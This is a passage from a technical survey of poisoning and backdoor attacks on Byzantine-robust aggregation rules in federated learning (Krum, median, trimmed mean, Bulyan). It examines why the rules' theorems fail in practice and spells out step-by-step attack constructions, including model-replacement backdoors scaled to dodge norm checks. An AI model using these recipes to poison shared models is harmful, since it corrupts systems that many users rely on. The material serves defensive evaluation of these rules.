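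| Rule | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 59.6% | 96.1% |
| Plain average | 7.3% | 36.9% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.7% | 100% | 55.6% | 95.3% |
| Bulyan | 84.3% | 99.9% | 51.9% | 95.3% |
| Krum | 95.1% | 100% | 52.5% | 95.2% |

A tenth of CIFAR-10 images belong to class 0, so a 7.3% success rate means the backdoor had practically no effect under the plain average. But that result depends on the attacker's settings. When Baruch and colleagues raised z to 1 and α to 0.5 on MNIST, the backdoor worked on 100% of the images under the plain average, and ordinary accuracy was still 95.6%.

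On MNIST, the backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point under every rule. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 7.7 points under the robust rules. Baruch and colleagues consider the CIFAR-10 drop "probably unsuspicious" when a server trains on a new task and its operator doesn't know what accuracy to expect. This is plausible for a first training run, but an operator who retrains a model regularly would probably investigate a drop from 60% to 52%.

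### Which step of the argument failed

The attack satisfies the assumptions developers are most likely to check. The data were i.i.d., and the share of malicious clients was within every rule's limit.

Krum's theorem also requires the honest variance to be small compared with the gradient. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, the standard deviation of a whole update must be below 4.3% of the length of the true gradient. The first version of the paper doesn't report whether this held. The abstract of the conference version says the variance is high enough for the attack even on MNIST, but a reviewer wrote that the submission hardly elaborated on this.

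Measurements in a similar setting suggest the premise failed. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* tracked the ratio of standard deviation to gradient length over the first 100 steps of training. With 18 clients, 5 of them malicious, MultiKrum needs a ratio of at most about 0.08. The ratio was higher than that even when clients averaged over 256 examples per update. The MNIST clients of Baruch and colleagues used 83 examples per update and would have needed an even lower ratio.

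The same paper also reports results for the attack on minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f updates that lie closest together. With 8 of 20 clients malicious, accuracy fell from 67% to about 40%, and the measurements again indicated that the rule's variance assumption didn't hold.

One NeurIPS reviewer concluded that the main message of Baruch and colleagues' paper might be a tautology, because it amounts to saying that defences don't work outside their own assumptions. The meta-review also noted that some of the rules may still be robust in their original setting. This is a fair objection to the claim that the attack defeats the theorems, but it doesn't help a developer who cites a theorem without measuring the variance. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) points out that the variance condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a measurement that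 violates it wouldn't prove that the rule fails.

There is better evidence that high variance makes the attack possible. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, had clients send a running average of their recent gradients, which reduces the noise relative to the gradient. They tested this averaging against two attacks, including the one discussed here, in experiments with 3,680 training runs. Whenever an attack had reduced the best accuracy by at least 20%, averaging raised it again, and in more than 60% of those cases it recovered at least 20%. This is a substantial improvement, but the attacks still did considerable damage in many cases.

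The tautology objection also doesn't apply to the later bound by Allouah and colleagues, which requires only an honest majority. For 51 clients, 10 of them malicious, the bound allows their slightly adapted Krum to return an update whose squared distance from the honest average is up to 7.9 times the honest variance. A malicious update with z = 1 has a squared distance about equal to the honest variance. So the guarantee holds by a wide margin even if Krum selects the malicious update in every round and the model ends up at 20% accuracy.

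Krum's original convergence result also allows this outcome. It permits a remaining gradient of up to η standard deviations of an update, and η is about 20 here. In the one-parameter example, the model stops where the true gradient equals the bias, so a bias of one standard deviation leaves a gradient well within the limit.

The argument therefore failed at the step from "the output stays within the bound" to "the model is accurate". That step holds only if a deviation as large as the honest variance, repeated in the same direction every round, would do little harm to this particular model. This was false on CIFAR-10, where shifting all updates by only half a standard deviation cut accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%.

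## Attacks that reverse the direction of learning

The attack by Baruch and colleagues hides small changes within the variance among honest updates. The attack by Xie and colleagues targets the direction of the combined update instead. Robust aggregation rules limit how far the combined update can be from the true gradient, but training makes progress only if the two point in roughly the same direction.

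Let g be the true gradient and F the combined update. A small step of size γ changes the model's loss by about

−γ · ⟨g, F⟩

where ⟨g, F⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors (multiply them parameter by parameter and add up the results). If the inner product is positive, the loss falls. If it is negative, the step makes the model worse.

A limit on distance protects the direction only while the gradient is long. If F is at most r away from g, the inner product can be as low as

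‖g‖ · (‖g‖ − r)

If an aggregation rule's output can be at most r = 0.5 from the true gradient, and the gradient has length 2, the inner product of the two is at least 3, so every permitted output lowers the loss. Once the gradient has shrunk to length 0.1, the inner product can be as low as −0.04, and a permitted output can point the wrong way. Gradients shrink as a model approaches a minimum of its loss, but the noise in the honest updates remains. Xie and colleagues call an attack that exploits this weakness "inner-product manipulation".

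### Reversing the median

Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, so the model moves as far as the honest average would have moved it, but in the opposite direction. How far the malicious values lie below the honest ones doesn't affect the median, but which side they lie on does. If the malicious clients had sent −4 and 4, the median would have been 0.1.

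Malicious clients generally carry out this attack by sending, for each parameter, values beyond all the honest ones in the direction opposite to the honest average. If the malicious clients are one short of a majority (n − 2f = 1), the median is the most extreme honest value in that direction. The attack reverses the parameter's update whenever that value has the opposite sign to the honest average.

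Xie and colleagues' theorem for the median says that malicious updates with ⟨g, E[F]⟩ < 0 exist if n − 2f = 1 and every entry of the true gradient satisfies

|gⱼ| < σ / √(n − f − 1)

where σ is a lower limit on the standard deviation of the honest updates in each parameter. With 25 clients, 12 of them malicious, every entry must be below 0.29σ.

However, the theorem needs another condition. The inequality behind it holds for the standard deviation of any list of numbers, but the theorem uses the standard deviation of the distribution the numbers come from. Suppose each of 13 honest clients sends 100 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise. The mean is 1 and σ is 9.95, so the limit is 2.9 and the theorem's condition holds. But the honest clients never send a negative value, so 12 malicious clients can't make the median negative.

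The danger is greater than the theorem implies when the noise is more ordinary. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 13 is on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attack reverses any parameter whose gradient is smaller than 1.67σ. The attack is much weaker when the attacker fraction is smaller. With 5 malicious clients out of 25, the median is the eighth-lowest of 20 honest values, about 0.31σ below the mean.

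### Reversing Krum

Extreme values don't work against Krum, which returns the update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. The attacker instead sends several copies of an update that points slightly the wrong way. In Xie and colleagues' example, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.217, and three malicious clients all send −0.1. With nine clients, three of them malicious, Krum adds up the squared distances to the four nearest neighbours:

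| Value | Krum score |
|---|---|
| −0.1 (malicious, three copies) | 0.0244 |
| 0 | 0.0304 |
| 0.02 | 0.0436 |
| 0.14 | 0.1060 |
| 0.26 | 0.1440 |
| 0.38 | 0.2160 |
| 0.5 | 0.4320 |

Krum returns −0.1. Each malicious value has two identical copies, which add nothing to its score, so only its distances to 0 and 0.02 count. The copies also lower the score of 0, but not by enough for Krum to select it. If the three malicious clients had sent −10 instead, Krum would have returned 0.14, which has the right sign.

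The theorem for Krum generalises this example. Let v̄ be the average of the honest updates. All malicious clients send −ε·v̄, where ε is a positive number, and Krum returns this update under four conditions:

1. n − 2f = 3, the highest number of malicious clients that Krum tolerates.
2. Every honest update lies within a distance of ‖v̄‖ from v̄.
3. Any two honest updates are at least ε·‖v̄‖ apart.
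4. The number of honest clients is greater than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

The proof compares the scores of malicious and honest updates. Of the neighbours that count towards a malicious update's score, all but two are identical copies of it, and those two are at most (2 + ε)·‖v̄‖ away. An honest update has no copies, and each of its neighbours is at least ε·‖v̄‖ away. With enough clients, the honest update's many small distances add up to more than the malicious update's two large ones.

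The fourth condition requires more than 20 honest clients for ε = 1 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1. An attacker using ε = 0.1 under this theorem would therefore need at least 882 malicious clients. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the small example shows. They can never all hold for a model with one parameter, because many numbers in a limited interval can't all be far apart.

### The tests on CIFAR-10

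Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier with five layers on CIFAR-10, using 25 clients and 50 images per update. After training had made some progress, they replaced the updates of randomly chosen clients in every round, 12 for the median and 11 for Krum, with −ε times the average of the remaining honest updates. They ran each experiment ten times, with these results:

| ε | Malicious update | Median | Krum |
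|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | opposite direction, ten times as long | failed | withstood the attack |
| 1 | opposite direction, same length | not tested | failed |
| 0.5 | opposite direction, half as long | not tested | failed |
| 0.1 | opposite direction, a tenth as long | failed | failed |
| 0 | all zeros | made no progress | not tested |
| −10 | right direction, ten times as long | withstood the attack | not tested |

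Xie and colleagues expected from their theorem that the median would be vulnerable to large values of ε, and they suggest that malicious values close to zero do damage by increasing the variance of training. A simpler explanation is that the median usually returns exactly what the attacker sent. Twelve identical values take up 12 consecutive places in a sorted list of 25, so one of them is in the middle unless all 13 honest values lie on the same side of them. With ε = 0, the median is therefore usually zero, and the model stops learning. Even if the true gradient in some parameter is half a standard deviation from zero, all 13 honest values have the same sign less than 1% of the time (again for normally distributed noise).

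A similar calculation explains Krum's results. Let s be the standard deviation of a whole honest update. Krum counts 12 neighbours here, so an honest update whose counted neighbours are all honest scores about 12 × 2s² = 24s². A malicious update's counted neighbours are ten copies of itself and two honest updates. For ε = 0.1, it has the lowest score when s exceeds about a third of the length of the true gradient. For ε = 1, s must exceed about 60% of that length, and for ε = 10, about seven times that length. The theorem covers none of the tested values of ε. With 14 honest clients, its fourth condition requires ε to be more than 1.38, which excludes 0.1 and 1, and its second and third conditions exclude 10.

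The defenders' own experiments missed this weakness because they used attacks that looked severe but weren't the worst available. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against an attacker who sent the opposite of the true gradient, scaled to a large length. This is the same attack with a large ε, which Krum withstands. Yin and colleagues tested the median with reversed labels. Xie and colleagues think it very likely that this put malicious values on both sides of the honest ones, where they largely cancel out.

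The new tests have their own limits, since malicious clients made up 48% of the total for the median and 44% for Krum. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* reports tests with smaller shares, in which 15 clients trained a classifier on pictures of clothing and the attacker used ε = 0.1. With moderate privacy noise, 3 malicious clients did so little damage that Krum, Bulyan, the median and minimum-diameter averaging performed almost equally well. With 6 malicious clients and more privacy noise, the choice of rule made a large difference. Xie and colleagues' attack was also weaker overall than Baruch and colleagues' attack. But these results don't show how strong the attack can be, because ε was the same for all rules and the clients averaged their gradients over many rounds, which reduces noise.

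### Which assumptions the attacks satisfied

Xie and colleagues write, "we do not argue that the theoretical guarantees in the previous work are wrong". But they also claim that their attacks can succeed while the earlier papers' assumptions hold, which can't be true for Krum.

Krum's theorem guarantees a positive inner product if its variance-to-norm premise holds. Under the conditions of Xie and colleagues' theorem, the inner product is negative, so the conditions of the two theorems can't both be met. In the example with nine clients, the standard deviation of the honest values is about 0.18 and the factor η in Krum's premise is 11.2. The premise requires the product of these two numbers to be below the honest average of 0.217, but it is about 2.0, more than nine times as large.

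Xie and colleagues recognise part of this problem, pointing out that the gradient approaches zero as training converges, so Krum's premise must eventually fail if the honest updates still contain noise. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* proves a version of this for clients that add random noise to protect privacy. Near any minimum of a smooth loss, some models have a gradient that is too small compared with that noise, so no rule can satisfy a premise of this type everywhere.

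The premise can hold only if the noise vanishes along with the gradient. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) calls this vanishing variance a "non-standard assumption". Blanchard and colleagues also conceded in 2017 that malicious clients may use the noise to bias Krum's choice in the "almost flat" region, where the gradient is small.

That region may include the starting point. The ratios measured in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* exceeded MultiKrum's limit of about 0.08 in the first 100 steps of training, even with 256 images per update. Updates from 50 images, as in Xie and colleagues' tests, would be about 2.3 times as noisy, so a comparable model would have a ratio above 0.18. With 25 clients, 11 of them malicious, Krum's limit is 0.017. These measurements come from one academic model and dataset, but they suggest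 that from the start of training, the ratio was at least ten times what Krum's premise allows.

Even so, the attack with ε = 0.1 needs a ratio of about 0.33 by the calculation above, almost twenty times Krum's limit. At ratios between those two values, Krum has no guarantee, but this attack doesn't work either. A developer who cites Krum's theorem would therefore need measurements from throughout training, including the late rounds, when the theorem's premise is hardest to satisfy.

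Yin and colleagues' guarantee for the median, by contrast, has no condition on the ratio of noise to gradient. It also allows some error in the final model, so steps near the minimum can be reversed without violating it. In the one-parameter model with loss μx²/2, 12 malicious clients out of 25 can shift the median by about 1.67σ, so training still converges, but to a point about 1.67σ/μ from the minimum.

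The CIFAR-10 test still violates Yin and colleagues' condition on the numbers of clients and parameters. With 12 of 25 clients malicious, the attacker fraction is 0.48, which leaves 0.02 of the 0.5 that the condition allows. The term that depends on the number of parameters would exceed 0.02 even for a model with a single parameter.

The later bound by Allouah and colleagues, which requires only an honest majority, provides the clearest case of an attack that stays within the assumptions. For the median with 12 malicious clients out of 25, the bound allows the output's squared distance from the honest average to be up to 676 times the honest variance. If the output took the lowest honest value in every parameter, its squared distance would be only about three times the honest variance. The output can therefore point in the wrong direction in every round and stay well within the bound, so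 for the median, meeting the bound does not show that the model is improving.

A developer can restore this step by adding a premise. For the median, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives the condition that the standard deviation of a whole honest update must be less than 1/√(n − f) of the gradient's length. With 12 malicious clients out of 25, the limit is 28%. This is much less strict than Krum's 1.7%, but the condition also fails near a minimum unless the noise disappears there.

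### A proposed definition based on direction

Xie and colleagues propose to replace the limit on distance with a requirement on direction. Under their definition, an aggregation rule tolerates Byzantine clients if

⟨g, E[F]⟩ ≥ 0

for any malicious updates, provided that all honest updates have the expected value g. Unlike the directional part of Krum's guarantee, this definition doesn't depend on a limit on the noise.

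The definition is too weak in two ways. A server that always returned zero would satisfy it and never learn anything, an example Yin and colleagues had already used to argue that robustness is worthless without accuracy. The definition also doesn't limit the length of the output, so a rule could satisfy it and still take steps large enough to make training fail. Blanchard and colleagues' definition avoids both problems because it requires a strictly positive inner product and limits the output's length.

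In another respect, the definition is too strict. Suppose there are three clients in random order, one of them malicious. Each honest client sends 1 with probability 55% and −1 otherwise, so g = 0.1. The malicious client sees the honest values and sends the opposite value if they agree. If they disagree, it sends −1 about 60% of the time and 1 otherwise. The server then receives two 1s and one −1 half the time, and two −1s and one 1 the other half. With g = −0.1, the mirror image of this strategy produces the same distribution.

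Since the server can't distinguish the two cases, its expected output must be the same in both. A positive expected output violates the definition if g is −0.1, and a negative one violates it if g is 0.1. Only an expected output of zero satisfies the definition in both cases, and a rule with that output makes no progress on average. So no useful rule can guarantee the right direction when the gradient is this small compared with the noise. Such a guarantee needs some premise like Krum's, though possibly a less strict one.

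At least one later paper, *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), still defines robustness by a squared distance of at most κ times the honest variance. A proof of this kind can correctly describe how much damage is possible, but the developer has to find out whether honest updates in the actual system agree well enough for the model to keep improving.

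## Poisoned updates optimised against a known rule

Baruch et al. and Xie et al. built their malicious updates from fixed formulas. Fang et al. tailored theirs to the server's aggregation rule by solving an optimisation problem in every round. Their attacks greatly increased the error of models trained under Krum, the trimmed mean and the median, even for logistic regression, a simple model that comes close to meeting the theorems' assumptions.

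### What the attacker maximises

For each parameter j, let sⱼ be 1 if the parameter would rise in this round without an attack, and −1 if it would fall. Let F be the combined update without the attack and F′ the combined update with it. The attacker chooses the malicious updates that maximise

Σ sⱼ · (Fⱼ − F′ⱼ)

The sum runs over all parameters. A change against the honest direction increases it, and a change in the honest direction reduces it.

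Fang and colleagues also tried an attacker who maximises the distance between F and F′ regardless of direction. For logistic regression on MNIST, this attacker did no damage under the trimmed mean or the median. The test error rates were 0.10 and 0.12 respectively, slightly lower than without an attack. Taking direction into account raised them to 0.52 and 0.29. Krum failed against both versions of the attack. For the trimmed mean and the median, which treat each parameter separately, these results support Xie and colleagues' point that a limit on distance does not capture what matters for training.

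### A step backwards for Krum

Against Krum, the attacker wants the server to select −λ·s, an update that moves every parameter by the same amount λ against the honest direction. An attacker who knows the honest updates finds λ as follows:

1. Calculate an upper limit for λ from the distances between honest updates, and start there.
2. Run Krum on the honest updates and f copies of −λ·s.
3. If Krum doesn't select −λ·s, halve λ and try again.
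4. Once Krum selects it, one malicious client sends −λ·s, and the others send random vectors within a distance of 0.01 from it.

As in Xie and colleagues' attack on Krum, the other malicious clients support the first by sending similar updates, but they don't send exact copies, since a server could easily detect those.

With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. For the malicious update −λ·s, 19 of these neighbours are also malicious, so nearly all of its score comes from the other 59, which are honest. If the data are i.i.d. and the model has many parameters, an honest update scores about 78 × 2 = 156 times the honest variance. A malicious update D standard deviations from the honest average scores about 59 × (1 + D²) times the honest variance, which is lower when D is below 1.28. Krum can therefore return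 an update up to about 1.28 standard deviations from the honest average. The squared distance is then about 1.6 times the honest variance, while Allouah and colleagues' bound for their adapted Krum allows 8 times.

### Values beyond the honest extreme for the trimmed mean and the median

For the other two rules, the attack works like the reversal of the median described earlier. For each parameter, every malicious client sends a value just beyond the most extreme honest value in the harmful direction. Fang and colleagues state that this solves the optimisation problem exactly.

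This works against the trimmed mean even though the rule removes every malicious value, because it also removes the same number of values from the other end, and those are all honest. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the server averages the 60 honest values that lie furthest in the harmful direction. For i.i.d. data with normally distributed noise, this average is about 0.42σ from the honest mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest values for that parameter. The median moves by about 0.32σ under the same attack.

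An attacker with partial knowledge knows only the updates that the malicious clients would have sent if they had trained honestly, and estimates the direction s from their average. For the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker then sets the malicious values three to four standard deviations from that average, which puts them beyond all 80 honest values with a probability of at least 90%. For Krum, the attacker runs the search on the same updates. In one experiment with 100 clients, the estimated direction was right for 76% of the parameters.

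### The results

In the main experiments, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and all clients took part in every round. The server knew the number of malicious clients and set the trimmed mean accordingly. Fang and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times and reported averages.

They controlled heterogeneity by dividing the clients into ten groups, one per digit, and sending each image to the group for its digit with probability p. A p of 0.1 corresponds to i.i.d. data. The default was 0.5, so about half of a client's images showed the same digit. The errors for logistic regression were as follows (guessing would give about 0.90):

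| Rule | No attack | Reversed labels | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

A developer who had tested the rules only with reversed labels would have concluded that they worked. When the attacker has full knowledge, the rules rank in the same order as the shifts calculated above for i.i.d. data, but this order doesn't always hold. For a neural network on MNIST, the full-knowledge attack raised the error from 0.06 to 0.23 under the trimmed mean and to 0.32 under the median. For a larger network on images of tissue from cancer patients, the error under the median rose from 0.17 to 0.63.

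The server could keep the best model from the whole run instead of the last one. With the MNIST network and an attacker who had partial knowledge, this reduced the error under the median from 0.28 to 0.11, but the error under Krum was still 0.69. Fang and colleagues add that an operator who watches for sudden increases in training error wouldn't see any, because the error keeps falling until training converges.

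### Why logistic regression matters

The strongest theorems about robust rules require a convex loss, so a defender of the theorems can reply that a rule's failure on a neural network is outside their scope. Fang and colleagues chose logistic regression, which has a convex loss, because the rules have theoretical guarantees for it.

However, the guarantees don't fully cover the main experiment. Yin and colleagues assume i.i.d. data, and their condition for the median would require far more than 100 clients for a model with 7,850 parameters. In this experiment, Krum's theorem requires the standard deviation of an honest update to be below 2.8% of the gradient's length. Each client averaged over 32 images, so the ratio would be 18% even if the standard deviation for a single image only equalled the gradient's length.

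Another experiment comes closer to the theorems' assumptions. Fang and colleagues distributed 6,000 MNIST images at random among the 100 clients, which makes the data approximately i.i.d., and again trained a logistic regression:

| Rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Krum | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
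| Median | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The trimmed mean is the best test of a theorem here, because its theorem has no condition on the number of parameters and the server trimmed the right share. (Strictly speaking, the loss would need an added penalty on large parameters to be strongly convex.) The trimmed mean's error still more than doubled. Unlike in Baruch and colleagues' experiments, the trimmed mean and the median did much better than the plain average, but Krum did worse than the plain average even here.

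Heterogeneity makes the attacks more harmful, but they also work without it. On the full MNIST dataset, the errors under the trimmed mean and the median rose with p, the degree of heterogeneity, with or without an attack, while Krum's error under attack fluctuated. Fang and colleagues suggest that diverse honest updates give the attacker more freedom in choosing poisoned updates.

### What the asymptotic rate leaves out

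Fang and colleagues attribute their results to the constant factors that the theorems omit. The bounds are asymptotic, so they describe only how the error shrinks as the amount of data grows.

The one-parameter model with the loss μx²/2 shows what such a constant can contain. Let τ be the standard deviation of the gradient for a single data point, so that σ = τ/√s for a client with s data points. The attack shifts the trimmed mean by 0.42σ against the honest direction, and the model stops where the true gradient μx equals this shift:

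x = 0.42 · τ / (μ√s)

For 20 malicious clients out of 100, the malicious term in Yin and colleagues' rate is f/(n√s) = 0.2/√s, so the actual error is 2.1 · τ/μ times that term. With τ = 1, this factor is 2.1 when μ = 1 and about 210 when μ = 0.01. In both cases, four times as much data per client halves the error, as the rate predicts, so a developer who knows only the rate can't tell the two cases apart.

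There is a second gap, which Fang and colleagues don't separate from the first. Yin and colleagues' rate concerns distances between parameters, whereas the experiments measure the share of wrong classifications. Even a bound with all its constants specified would need a further argument, about this particular model, to connect parameter distance to classification error.

Explicit constants may not help much anyway. Allouah and colleagues' bound for the trimmed mean has them, and with 20 malicious clients out of 100 it allows a squared deviation of 2.7 times the honest variance. The 0.42σ shift in the attack that more than doubled the error is a squared deviation of only 0.18 times that variance, about a fifteenth of what the bound allows.

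### Attacks on the wrong rule

A server could keep its aggregation rule secret. Fang and colleagues tested how well their attacks work if the attacker guesses wrong, using logistic regression on MNIST and partial knowledge:

| Attack designed for | Error under Krum | Error under trimmed mean | Error under median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

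The attack on the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, probably because its updates went beyond the honest clients' extreme values in every parameter, which put them far from their neighbours. The attack on Krum did some damage under the other two rules. Against Bulyan, which uses Krum in its first stage, it raised the error from 0.14 to 0.36, even though the 20 malicious clients were within Bulyan's limit.

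Secrecy therefore helps against these particular attacks. But the next generation of attacks didn't need to know the rule.

### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, start from the observation that robust rules tend to reject updates far from the rest. Their attacker computes the honest average g, chooses a harmful direction p, and has every malicious client send

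g + γ · p

with the largest γ that satisfies one of two conditions:

- **Min-Max:** the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
- **Min-Sum:** the sum of its squared distances to all honest updates is no greater than the same sum for the most outlying honest update.

Neither condition refers to the server's rule. An attacker who can't see the honest clients' updates substitutes the ones the malicious clients would have sent if they were honest. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also built attacks for known rules. These use a finer search than Fang and colleagues' attack, which stops at the first λ that works and can miss a working value almost twice as large.

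The experiments mostly used i.i.d. data because it is the hardest to attack. 20% of the clients were malicious, and results were averaged over three runs. The table below shows how many percentage points each attack took off the best accuracy of a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 50 clients. The attackers couldn't see the honest clients' updates.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang and colleagues | Tailored to the rule | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
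|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 19.8 | 43.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6% | 11.2 | 35.3 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 11.8 | 34.6 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 12.9 | 45.0 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.6 | 39.1 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

For several of these rules, it made little difference whether the attacker knew which one was in use. Under Bulyan, both general attacks did more damage than the tailored one, which shows that the tailored attack wasn't the worst possible. MNIST was harder to attack, as in Baruch and colleagues' experiments. With full knowledge, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 11.0 points under the trimmed mean and 4.4 under the median.

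Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also report that Min-Max and Min-Sum usually beat Baruch and colleagues' attack, but the comparison may be unfair. For i.i.d. data and a model with many parameters, both conditions allow a distance of about one standard deviation from the honest average. If p follows the spread of each parameter, as it did on CIFAR-10, the result is close to Baruch and colleagues' attack with z = 1. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead set z by the published formula, which gives only 0.25 to 0.47 for 50 clients, ten of them malicious, depending on the version, so some of the improvement may come from a larger z.

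They conclude that "convergence is not enough" because the attacked models converged to poor local optima. This explanation fits neural networks but can't account for Fang and colleagues' results on logistic regression, since a convex loss has no poor local optima. There, the constant push must have moved the point at which training stops.

*FedReview* (2024) casts doubt on how far these results generalise. It reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum were ineffective in practical federated learning even when the server had no defence, and that earlier tests mostly used gradients or updates from few training steps. The reason is easiest to see when p points directly against g, which makes the malicious update g · (1 − γ/‖g‖). This update still points forwards if γ is smaller than the length of g. Since γ is about one standard deviation, the update points backwards only if the noise exceeds the gradient.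 After many local training steps, the updates may be too large for the noise to exceed them. But this argument doesn't cover directions based on the spread of each parameter. Against MultiKrum on CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack reduced accuracy by 36.8 points with such a direction, compared with 14.2 for the direct reversal.

### XFED: malicious clients that don't communicate

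In all these attacks, the malicious clients share information and agree on what to send. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, removed this requirement. They have in mind malware that infects many phones and then acts on each phone separately. In every round, a malicious client does the following:

1. It trains honestly and obtains the parameters φ.
2. For each parameter, it takes the shared model's changes in all past rounds and computes their median and their median absolute deviation (the typical distance from that median).
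3. It adds four times the deviation to the median. The length of the resulting vector is μ, the size of the attack.
4. It sends φ − μ · φ/‖φ‖.

The client needs only its own data and the models the server sends to everyone. In the formulas, φ contains all the model's parameters, not just the latest change, so the last step pulls the whole model towards zero. All clients start the round with the same parameters, which probably explains why the malicious ones push in nearly the same direction without exchanging messages.

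Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets with 20% malicious clients. They measured the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, over the last tenth of the rounds. On two of the i.i.d. datasets, the results compare with Fang and colleagues' attack as follows:

| Rule | MNIST, XFED | MNIST, Fang | CIFAR-10, XFED | CIFAR-10, Fang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 85.2 | 76.5 | 72.2 |
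| Median | 12.2 | 14.3 | 26.1 | 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| MultiKrum | 12.5 | 11.9 | 21.9 | 12.6 |

Mouri and colleagues write that XFED outperforms earlier attacks in almost all cases, which overstates its results against the median and the trimmed mean here. But Fang and colleagues' attacker knows the rule and coordinates the clients, while XFED's attacker does neither. XFED also worked on logistic regression with naturally heterogeneous data from 30 people's phones. It reduced accuracy by 12.2 points under the median and 15.5 under the trimmed mean, compared with 0.9 and 3.3 for Fang and colleagues' attack.

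Some of the paper's comparisons need checking. It reports two separate experiments with different accuracies before the attack. Under the plain average, the median and MultiKrum, the losses from Min-Max and from the attacks by Fang and colleagues and by Baruch and colleagues are the same in both experiments to two decimal places. Independent runs would be very unlikely to match this closely, and the figures for XFED do differ between the two experiments.

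Another problem with all these numbers is that results for the same attack and rule vary widely between experiments. Three papers tested Fang and colleagues' attack on MNIST with roughly i.i.d. data, 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and partial knowledge. With the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule, accuracy fell by 15 points in Fang and colleagues' test, 1.7 in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's and 21.3 in Mouri and colleagues'. The models, training methods and amounts of data differed, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr counted the best model of each run. A loss of less than two points in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that the same rule will withstand the same attack in another, and a developer would have to repeat the attack on the system the security claim covers.

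## Backdoors planted by replacing the shared model

Most of the attacks described so far make the model worse in general, but Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues planted backdoors in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). They mainly attacked a server that uses plain averaging to combine updates. Averaging has no robustness guarantee, so their best-known results don't contradict any theorem about Krum or the median. They tested Krum separately, and later papers attacked both kinds of rule.

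### One update that replaces the model

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' set-up, the server selects n of the N clients in the whole population each round and computes

x(t+1) = x(t) + (η/N) · (V₁ + … + Vₙ)

Here each V is a client's change in parameters after local training, and η is the server's learning rate. If η = N/n, the server applies the plain average of the updates.

The attacker starts from the current shared model and trains a model b that performs the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. The malicious client then sends

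V = (N/η) · (b − x(t))

The factor N/η cancels the server's η/N, which leaves

x(t+1) = b + (η/N) · (sum of the honest updates)

The new shared model is therefore the backdoored model plus the honest clients' contribution. With N = 100 and η = 1, the attacker multiplies the difference between the two models by 100. If a parameter is 3 in the shared model and 3.2 in the backdoored one, the malicious client sends 20. If the honest updates add up to 0.5, the parameter's new value in the shared model is 3 + 20.5/100 = 3.205.

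Blanchard and colleagues had already shown that one client can set the average to any value if it knows the other updates. Model replacement doesn't require that knowledge, because the honest updates increasingly cancel out as training converges, leaving the backdoored model nearly unchanged. An attacker who doesn't know N or η can raise its scaling factor each round and check whether the backdoor works. In the tests, factors below 100 also gave high backdoor accuracy.

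### Making the update look ordinary

A server that inspects updates could reject one that is 100 times too long. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that the attacker minimises:

α · (classification loss) + (1 − α) · (anomaly)

The classification loss covers both ordinary and backdoor examples. The anomaly term represents what the server's detector measures, such as the distance or angle between the submitted model and the shared one. The attacker minimises this sum before scaling, which keeps the backdoored model close to the shared one and makes the scaled update less conspicuous.

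If the server rejects updates longer than some limit S, the attacker can scale its update b − x by S/‖b − x‖, the largest factor that still passes. Several malicious clients can also split the change among their updates. An attacker controlling 5 of the 100 clients in a round reached 50% backdoor accuracy while sending updates of normal length.

Checking each submitted model's accuracy wouldn't help much on heterogeneous data. In one image-classification test, the shared model was 91% accurate, but 28 of 100 honest clients at least once submitted a model no better than guessing. A server that rejected all such models would lose many honest contributions.

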